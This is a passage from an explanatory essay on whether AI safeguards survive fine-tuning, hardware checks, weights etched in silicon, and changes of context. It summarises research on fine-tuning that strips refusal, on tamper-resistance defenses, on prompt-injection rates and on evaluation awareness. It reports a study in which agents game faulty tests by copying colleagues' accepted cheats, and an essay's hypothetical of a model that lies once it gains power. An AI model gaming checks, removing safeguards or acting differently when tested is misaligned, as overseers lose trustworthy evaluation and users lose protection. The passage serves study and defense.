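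AMD has treated software and firmware attacks differently from TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a dishonest cloud company that controls both software and firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025 and that AMD has since issued patches for three generations of processors. Mior exploits a separate flaw, and AMD dates its first firmware fix for it to August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers another update in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The Mior researchers tested only one current chip but think that two older generations may also be vulnerable.

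For flaws like these, a verifier can refuse attestations from machines that have not installed the updates. This does not work if an attacker has extracted a machine's signing key, because the attacker can use it to sign a statement that the machine is up to date.

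## Fine-tuning away safeguards, and chips that would refuse altered models

A small change to a model's weights can remove its safeguards while leaving its abilities nearly intact. Signatures and attestation can reveal such a change.

Training produces a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that the model uses to write a recipe or translate a letter, so refusal is not a separate part that an engineer could lock. Any further training changes some of those weights, so it can weaken refusal even if nobody intends it to.

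### How harmless training can weaken refusal

The toy network from earlier computes s = 3h − 2p − 1, where h is a request's resemblance to harmful requests and p its resemblance to medical questions, and refuses if s is above 0. Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products downloads the network and finds that it refuses a harmless question about bleach. The question has h = 0.5 and p = 0, so its score is 0.5, slightly above the threshold. The shop fine-tunes the network to answer it.

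For simplicity, suppose the loss is the score itself and only the weight on h changes. The score for this question rises by 0.5 for each unit of that weight. With a step size of 0.2, each training step lowers the weight by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. After 11 steps the weight has fallen from 3 to 1.9, and the network answers the question.

| Request | h | p | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
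| Harmless question about bleach | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (refuses) | −0.05 (answers) |
| Plainly harmful request | 1 | 0 | 2 (refuses) | 0.9 (refuses) |
| Harmful request with some medical wording | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (refuses) | −0.1 (complies) |

The network now does what the shop wanted, but it also complies with a harmful request that it used to refuse, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. A quick test with a plainly harmful request would miss this, because the network would still refuse.

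Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported this effect in real language models. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened the models' safety training, though less than deliberate attempts did. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recounts that deliberately compromising a model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service took only ten examples and less than 20 cents. The models in that research included GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published, so the problem affects any model that customers can fine-tune.

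Those models are now obsolete, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still lists accidental loss of safeguards among the main risks of releasing a leading model's weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models itself.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the safeguards of 21 open-weight models survive nine kinds of tampering, most of which involve fine-tuning. An automatic grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing.

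A model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted a result only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Qwen3-8B, for example, originally answered 59% of the questions correctly, so it had to score at least 53% after fine-tuning. Without this limit, the version with the highest harmfulness score answered only 18% correctly.

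Even with the cap, every model's worst harmfulness score was above 0.74. For ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. One version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Some of these models had weak safeguards from the start. One version of Mistral scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so tampering accounts for only part of its high final score. Most of the models were also small, but in preliminary trials larger models were no more resistant, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93.

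Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most resistant, called TAR, was modestly safer than ordinary Llama 3, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But the training also lowered the share of knowledge questions it answered correctly before any tampering, from about 45% to about 18%.

### Training a model to resist

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defenses and sorts them into two strategies. Some defenses try to make harmful training ineffective. Others let it remove the safeguards but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, so that it becomes useless.

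Many of these defenses simulate an attack while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, the developer minimizes

L(w) + λR(w′)

where w is the model's weights and w′ is what they become after the simulated attack. L is the ordinary loss, which is low when the model is safe and useful. R is a penalty for whatever the developer wants to prevent after the attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. If R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, training favors weights that keep refusing. If R is high when the attacked model is still good at ordinary tasks, training favors weights that fall apart.

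The simulated attack has to stop at some point, whereas a person who has the weights can keep training. The toy network refuses a plainly harmful request as long as the weight on h stays above 1. The developer could raise that weight from 3 to 10, so that removing the refusal would take more steps, but it would still be possible. The network would also refuse a harmless request with h = 0.2, because 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. Real defenses are much more sophisticated, but making a model more resistant often still makes it less useful.

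Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four models, with three training runs for each combination. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most severe test of Llama 3.1, the six defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, an outcome some of the defenses are designed to produce.

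Results like these differ greatly from what the inventors of such defenses usually report. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers proposing defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defense, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. (A step may use more than one example, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

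The gap probably comes more from the choice of test than from dishonesty. An inventor usually tests a defense against one fixed attack, while an independent team searches for an attack that works. In TamperBench, for example, Hossain and colleagues adjusted a defense called Booster to resist a deliberately weakened attack, and Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, none of the adjusted defenses kept the score below 0.82.

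Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". Making fine-tuning onerous does not guarantee a model's behavior, because a guarantee would have to hold however long the user trained the model.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Fine-tuning can quickly stop a model from refusing to share what it has learned, but teaching it a new subject takes longer.

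O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the ones it classed as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

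The filtered models knew much less about the chosen topics but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering harder to undo than a leading method of "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. In its largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the strictest filter took 13 times as much text as undoing the unlearning.

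These are real improvements, but 10,000 steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. The estimate assumes the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, and either requirement could be harder to meet than the computing cost.

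Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with the size of the model but was only about $80 even for the largest, which had three billion weights.

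The newest defense adds active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data, but kept some of them for a special step after every 50 ordinary ones. The special step reverses the usual direction of training:

w ← w + cη · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on medical text, η is the usual step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to its predictions on other text.

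The effect grew with model size. At 113 million weights, matching an unfiltered model on medical text took three times as much fine-tuning for a suppressed model as for one protected by filtering alone. At about a billion weights, it took 20 times as much, though that was still only 2.09 million word fragments, or roughly 0.01% of the model's training text. Glarou and Jaggi tested no larger models, so the method's effect on leading models, which are much bigger, is still unknown.

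Filtering also leaves two problems that suppression would not obviously solve. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. And according to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. So a developer can keep a model ignorant of a subject for some time by leaving out documents, but can't give it a rule like "do not help anyone commit a crime" that way.

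### On a server and at home

Whether anyone notices altered weights depends mostly on who controls the computer. (Training is not the only cause of changes, since faults or attackers can also corrupt stored weights in a computer's memory.)

Signatures can expose an intruder's changes to the weights on a provider's servers, and attestation may let a remote user detect that the provider has swapped the weights. Neither check detects damage from changes the provider has approved. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service and the provider signs the result, the new weights pass both checks even if the model refuses less than before.

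Nothing forces users to check a model's signature on their own machines. They can run the model with software that ignores the signature, and can leave out any separate filter that came with it. The check would detect that the weights have changed, but this does not help when the user is the one who changed them. Write-once memory does not help either, because if a manufacturer sold the approved weights in mask ROM, a user could copy them into ordinary memory and fine-tune the copy.

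The developer cannot take the weights back either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could return to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people would have to choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that the developer of an open-weight model can no longer see how people use it, and may never learn that it needs correcting.

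This matters more because open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

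If this continues, open-weight models will probably match a closed model's abilities within months, and people can remove their safeguards. Not everyone will be able to remove them right away. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so for the most capable models the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

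### Chips that run only approved work

Nobody can control every copy of a file, so some researchers propose controlling the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are a better target than data or algorithms because people cannot copy them and a few companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones.

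They describe AI chips that would operate only with a license. Their report also covers the parts such a chip might need, including counters that can only go up, secure meters and protected memory. Put together, these could work as follows:

1. A regulator signs a license that names one chip and permits a certain amount of computation.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that it trusts, much as a phone checks its firmware.
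3. The chip compares the license number with a counter and rejects any license it has already used.
4. A meter subtracts each operation from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new license.

Each step is a fixed calculation with a definite answer, so permanent circuits could perform it reliably. But the rule applies to the amount of computation, not its purpose. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* once would take about ten hours on one powerful GPU. A license for 1,000 hours on that chip, which a small company might reasonably request, would allow a hundred such runs.

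A stricter chip would also check which model it is running. The license could contain the hashes of approved models, and the chip would refuse to run weights with any other hash. Casper and colleagues call this hardware locking. It would extend secure boot from the firmware to the model, and the chip's owner could not turn it off.

Some of what a chip would need to refuse altered models already exists. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some security features that could support such checks, such as secure boot and isolated execution, are already common in AI chips because they protect against intruders. Phones and game consoles have also refused unsigned software for years, although owners can sometimes get around this by exploiting flaws in the boot ROM. But reliably identifying the code and model a chip is running when its owner tries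 to disguise them is still a research problem, and Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved tasks.

### Recognizing a forbidden model

A chip could apply several kinds of rule, each with a different weakness:

| Rule in the chip | What it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse models on a list | Exact copies of a forbidden model | Any change to the weights gives a new hash |
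| Run only models on a list | Altered copies of approved models | Somebody has to approve every legitimate change |
| Limit the amount of computation | Very large projects without a license | Removing safeguards takes little computation |

A list of forbidden hashes is nearly useless here, because changing the last decimal place of one of a model's eight billion weights gives the model a new hash and almost certainly has no noticeable effect on its answers.

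A list of permitted hashes is much stronger, but maintaining it would take an enormous amount of work. Gomes reports that by 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that its users increasingly publish adapted versions of existing ones. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records would need approval for the result and for each later update. Compressed copies and adapters would need approval too, and the chip would have to check the weights it actually multiplies, not just the original file.

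The approving authority would then have to decide which changes are acceptable. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, which might identify a descendant of a known model even if its hash is new. But the clinic's version and a criminal's version could descend from the same model. To tell them apart, the authority would have to test how each behaves, and good test results do not guarantee how a model will behave later. The cleaning-products shop might well get approval for its altered network, which still refuses plainly harmful requests.

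### Existing chips, costs and control

Even a perfect rule in new chips would not affect the ones people already own. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing. They suggest two kinds of external device that owners could add to existing data centers, one to intercept the data that chips send each other and one to measure physical quantities such as power consumption. Inspectors could then compare the readings with what the owner claims to be running.

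These devices are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a leading model. They suit that purpose because such projects are hard to hide and few organizations can afford them. Fine-tuning is easier to hide because a job can fit on one chip, leaving no traffic between chips to intercept, and ten hours of work hardly shows up in a data center's electricity use.

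O'Gara and colleagues also want to concentrate on the largest developers. According to figures they cite, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would hardly affect other uses of computing. But this focus leaves out ordinary computers, and Gomes points out that people can already run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware. To cover those machines, a government would need something like Fredenburg's plan to put the check in every processor, which would cost much more and be much more intrusive.

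The check would also have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against physical tampering, possibly even by governments, essential but still an open challenge. The attacks on attestation in 2025 and 2026 suggest how difficult this will be. People might also avoid the check by buying unrestricted chips illegally. Gomes cites a smuggling network that American authorities broke up in 2025, which had moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled GPUs in about eight months.

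Whoever issues the licenses could use that power for purposes other than safety. A government could refuse licenses to political opponents or foreign competitors, and anyone who stole the signing key could approve anything. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to agree before such a mechanism is used for enforcement. For example, a chip might accept a restriction only if three of five governments had signed it. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

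Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more favorable to hardware checks despite similar worries. Among the alternatives, a ban on releasing weights concerns Gomes most. The United States has about three quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, so other countries depend heavily on models they can download. A ban might push their users toward unmonitored services. Hardware checks could provide some oversight while still letting weights circulate, preferably under an international body like the one for nuclear energy. Gomes acknowledges that older chips, large-scale attestation and civil liberties are unresolved problems.

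The argument is reasonable as a comparison of policies. But it needs checks that work on the computers where people alter models, and existing proposals cover those computers least.

### Sealed modules for weights

A sealed module would protect a model by keeping its weights from users altogether. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts which AI security work matters most, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" ranked eighth in importance. The entry recommends designing and building such hardware to protect weights against theft and misuse, so AI companies cannot yet buy it.

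In a typical design, the developer would send encrypted weights to the module, and only circuits inside it would hold the decryption key. The module would accept a prompt, run the network and return the answer, but it would have no command for reading or changing the weights. Sensors in the casing would erase the key if someone tried to open it. This would prevent users from fine-tuning the weights and keep an intruder who takes over the rest of the server from copying them.

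This would protect a closed model much better than a signature, because the module would prevent changes that a signature can only reveal. It would not protect a model whose weights are already public, since people could fine-tune other copies. The developer would also need a way to install corrected weights, and that process would have to be as secure as the module.

Casper and colleagues discuss two other ways to let people use a model without having all of it. A developer could release most of the network's layers and keep the rest on a server. The user's computer would then have to contact the server for every word fragment, which is slow, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead release the weights in an encrypted form that allows calculation without decryption. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while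 even a small language model has billions.

None of these would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users could not run the whole model independently. Since a developer cannot seal weights after publishing them, these options might be useful as a trial stage to watch how people use a model before deciding whether to publish.

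## Why a model with unchanged weights can still break a rule

Suppose a manufacturer ensures that no one, including the owner, can change a model's weights. The model may still obey a rule one day and break it the next, because its output also depends on the input, which is different every time. Engineers can now observe this in practice, since some chips have a language model's weights built into their circuits.

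### Models etched in silicon

An ordinary AI chip repeatedly fetches weights from memory, which takes time and a great deal of energy. A chip built for one model can avoid this. In February 2026 the Toronto startup Taalas presented HC1, a chip that contains Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives its speed as nearly 17,000 word fragments a second. A finished chip runs only that model. The chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, as 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

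HC1 satisfies the integrity condition about as well as any device could, but its owner can still set how much text the model takes in at once and load low-rank adapters, according to *The path to ubiquitous AI* by Taalas's chief executive, Bajic. Such adapters can weaken the model's safeguards without altering the silicon. The etched weights also only approximate Llama 3.1's original weights, because Taalas stored them in three or six bits each. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality, so earlier safety tests of Llama 3.1 do not automatically apply to the chip.

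*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) goes further, proposing to turn each weight into a circuit that can multiply by only that number. To multiply x by 0.375, for example, the circuit adds x/4 and x/8. The chip has no rewritable memory for weights or conversations, but it needs an ordinary computer to convert text into numbers, store the conversation, calculate how strongly each earlier part of the text should affect the next step, and pick each word fragment.

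The stored conversation can be surprisingly large. In Li's design for a model with seven billion weights, the chip sends the computer 512 kilobytes for every word fragment. A conversation of 4,000 fragments therefore takes up about 2 gigabytes, while the weights themselves would take 3.5 gigabytes at four bits each. Software on the computer can rewrite any of those 2 gigabytes. (Li has simulated the full design and built only small test circuits.)

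Other researchers have proposed more unusual designs. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a chip that stores a model's weights in the layout of its metal wiring. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) suggests using optical or semiconductor materials whose physical behavior would do most of the calculation. Both designs aim to run models with far less energy, but a model would still need an input.

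### How context changes the output

A model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. This usually includes the system prompt and the conversation so far, and may include web pages, documents and the results of programs the model has run. Many chatbots also have stored memories, which are notes that software saves from one conversation and inserts into a later one. All of these can change while the weights stay the same.

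Context is powerful because of a calculation called attention, which language models repeat in every layer. The fixed weights give each earlier piece of text a match score s, which measures its relevance to the current step, and a value v, which is what it contributes. The network then takes a weighted average of the values, in which piece i has the share

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Suppose a positive average leads a model to cheat on a programming test and a negative one leads it to follow the rules. The rule against cheating has a match score of 2 and a value of −1. A record of a colleague's successful cheat has a score of 3 and a value of +1, and a colleague's warning has a score of 3 and a value of −1. (These numbers are invented, and a real model combines thousands of such averages.) Since e² is about 7.4 and e³ about 20.1, the results are:

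| Context | Calculation | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | −7.4 / 7.4 | −1 | Follows the rule |
| Rule and cheat | (−7.4 + 20.1) / 27.5 | 0.46 | Cheats |
| Rule, cheat and warning | (−7.4 + 20.1 − 20.1) / 47.6 | −0.16 | Follows the rule |

The rule is present every time and the weights never change, but the rule's share of the average falls from 100% to 27% when the cheat appears. In Li's design, the attached computer does this averaging, so even the calculation would happen outside the immutable chip.

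AI companies use context to make their models safer. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chatbot's system prompt than without a system prompt. Filters outside the model also affect safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A user who knew which weights were running still could not tell from that which of the two products they were using.

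### Cheating that spreads between unchanged models

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much context can affect obedience to one clear rule. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as one agent. The predictions and methods were written down in advance, and all the agents ran on released models with fixed weights.

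Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents' instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

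Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' code. The record showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Among agents whose record showed a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work.

The difference between 7% and 94% has more than one cause. Team agents were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, or 44%, without any example to copy. A later experiment kept the sentence and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

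| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a large effect on all three models, and one sentence about how the check worked had a large effect on Luna.

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. Both probably contribute. With an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the colleague, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The drop supports the first explanation, but 68% is still high, which supports the second. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them afterward still cheated.

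Warnings from honest colleagues helped if they came early enough. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A similar note placed in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

Seeing an accepted cheat could still influence agents on a later task. The next problem came with a blank record, and 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated on it. Agents that had also started with a blank record did so only 32% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Deleting the conversation therefore removed most of the effect, though the weights did not change in either case.

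Not every model behaved like this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Training can evidently make a model much less susceptible, although Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. The study used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

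Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's chip, was one of two small open-weight models that also cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid ran it on an ordinary GPU, but there is no reason to expect that etching its weights into a chip would change the result. Storing the rule against cheating in mask ROM would not help either, because every agent already had that rule in its instructions.

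Some evidence of similar effects comes from outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up unwanted behavior from a shared message board, though it is unclear how strongly the board influenced them.

### Hostile text in web pages and documents

Vaid's agents picked up a bad habit from their colleagues' ordinary work, but an attacker can also write text to mislead a model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read during another task, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advertisement could contain such text. As with a developer's rules, only training teaches the network to treat the user's request and the attacker's text differently.

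That training has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks the model resisted in the company's tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's browser tests and from a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
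| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The rates from different tests are not comparable, because the tests use different attacks and count attempts differently. The rates also do not show how likely a real break-in is, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's figures. Those figures measure how often deliberate attacks succeed in test environments. Most web pages contain no attack, and a company may have other defenses.

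At a rate of 0.21%, an agent that encountered 1,000 attacks like those in OpenAI's test would still follow about two of them. The best current models are much harder to mislead than those of a year ago, but their developers have measured low failure rates without proving that failures cannot happen.

### What a clean test can establish

The calculation that gave a limit of 0.6% for 500 attested prompts works for any number n of independent trials. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result comes from:

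(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 10,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
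| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. In Vaid's experiment, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect record, but over only 84 cases, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%. The cases were also not fully independent, since they were six attempts at each of 14 problems.

The formula also assumes that the grader notices every failure and that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit for 10,000 trials doubles to 0.06%. Getting a random sample is much harder than grading accurately.

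Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was more vulnerable to prompt injection when its inputs changed. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. By the formula, the success rate there was probably below 1.5%. But when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, about twelve times that limit. The 1.5% limit applied only to the coding environment.

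The same results show that repeated attempts are not independent. Attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, they would have reached that level by about the eighth. Some targets were probably much easier than others, so many attempts on a few targets give less information than the formula suggests.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this by examining Claude Mythos 5.2's internal calculations. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the model behave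 better or worse, or by how much. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, real use is a different kind of input from the test, and the formula's limit does not cover real use.

OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its GPT-6 Astra results "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Arvan's argument against testing

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that no test can reliably show what goals a model has learned. He argues that safety testing at best creates an illusion of progress.

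Arvan argues that researchers can observe a language model in only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of situations it might face, and that some of the most important, such as having real power over humanity, are too dangerous to try. In his example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Until that moment, both possibilities fit all the same evidence. Arvan applies the same reasoning to research on a model's internal workings, since those findings also come from a limited set of cases. Giving the model better goals does not help, because researchers cannot tell whether it has learned them as intended.

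Arvan overstates the number of possible prompts by calling it uncountable. A model with a fixed limit on input length can receive only a finite number. That is still far too many to test, so the argument holds. It rests on an old problem about reasoning from experience, the same one that Wittgenstein's pupil raises.

Arvan is therefore right that testing cannot provide a guarantee, but it can still be informative, because two explanations can both fit the evidence without being equally likely. People rely on this whenever they approve a medicine or board an aircraft. Arvan's article relies on it too when it recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behavior. Expecting deterrence to work means predicting future behavior from a limited number of past cases.

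Partial evidence can reduce risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a harmful hidden goal, and that a test would expose such a goal half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%. After five independent tests, it falls to about 0.03%. However, the tests may not be independent, since a model that recognizes one may recognize all five. Passing them also doesn't make a goal that none of them can expose any less likely. Arvan deliberately chose an example of this last kind.

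Even that example is weaker when the weights are fixed. A network etched in silicon has no clock, so it can get the date only from its input. Researchers can therefore test its 2026 behavior in advance by writing that date into the prompt. Such a model also cannot acquire new goals through later training, which removes one of Arvan's concerns. However, convincingly simulating power over humanity is harder than supplying a false date, and the results for Mythos 5.2 suggest that models are getting better at recognizing artificial situations.

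Developers already combine several kinds of partial evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden faults across its models' behavior are very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, analysis of the training actually used, and direct assessment of the models. The report separately considers whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm if such a fault existed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Such an argument can justify confidence, but its conclusions are probabilities, and it comes from the company that sells the models.

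### The price of freezing a model

If testing will always miss some faults, being able to correct them later matters a great deal, but no one can train a fault out of etched weights. Li names immutability as the design's main limitation and suggests using the design for models that need replacing only every year or two. Li admits that this may be optimistic, since Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after about three months.

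Taalas's two-month turnaround reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to replace every chip already in use, as with a flaw in a phone's boot ROM. Meanwhile, an attacker who finds text that makes one copy break a rule can use it on every other copy, and can keep looking for more.

A model whose weights are permanently fixed can't be trained to resist prompt injection better, and progress on that problem has been rapid. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI credits training against an automated attacker for much of its progress. A company that had etched Sol's weights into silicon would still have Sol's higher rate of successful attacks.

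Some faults can be fixed more quickly. When Anthropic found weaknesses in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some areas of child safety, it dealt with most of them by changing the chatbot's system prompt, and planned to address them through training in later models. The owner of an etched model could also change the system prompt, or load a corrective adapter. But both must be writable for this to work, so other people may be able to change them too. Li suggests a compromise that makes about two thirds of the weights permanent and keeps the rest in rewritable memory. That would allow some retraining, including retraining that removes safeguards.

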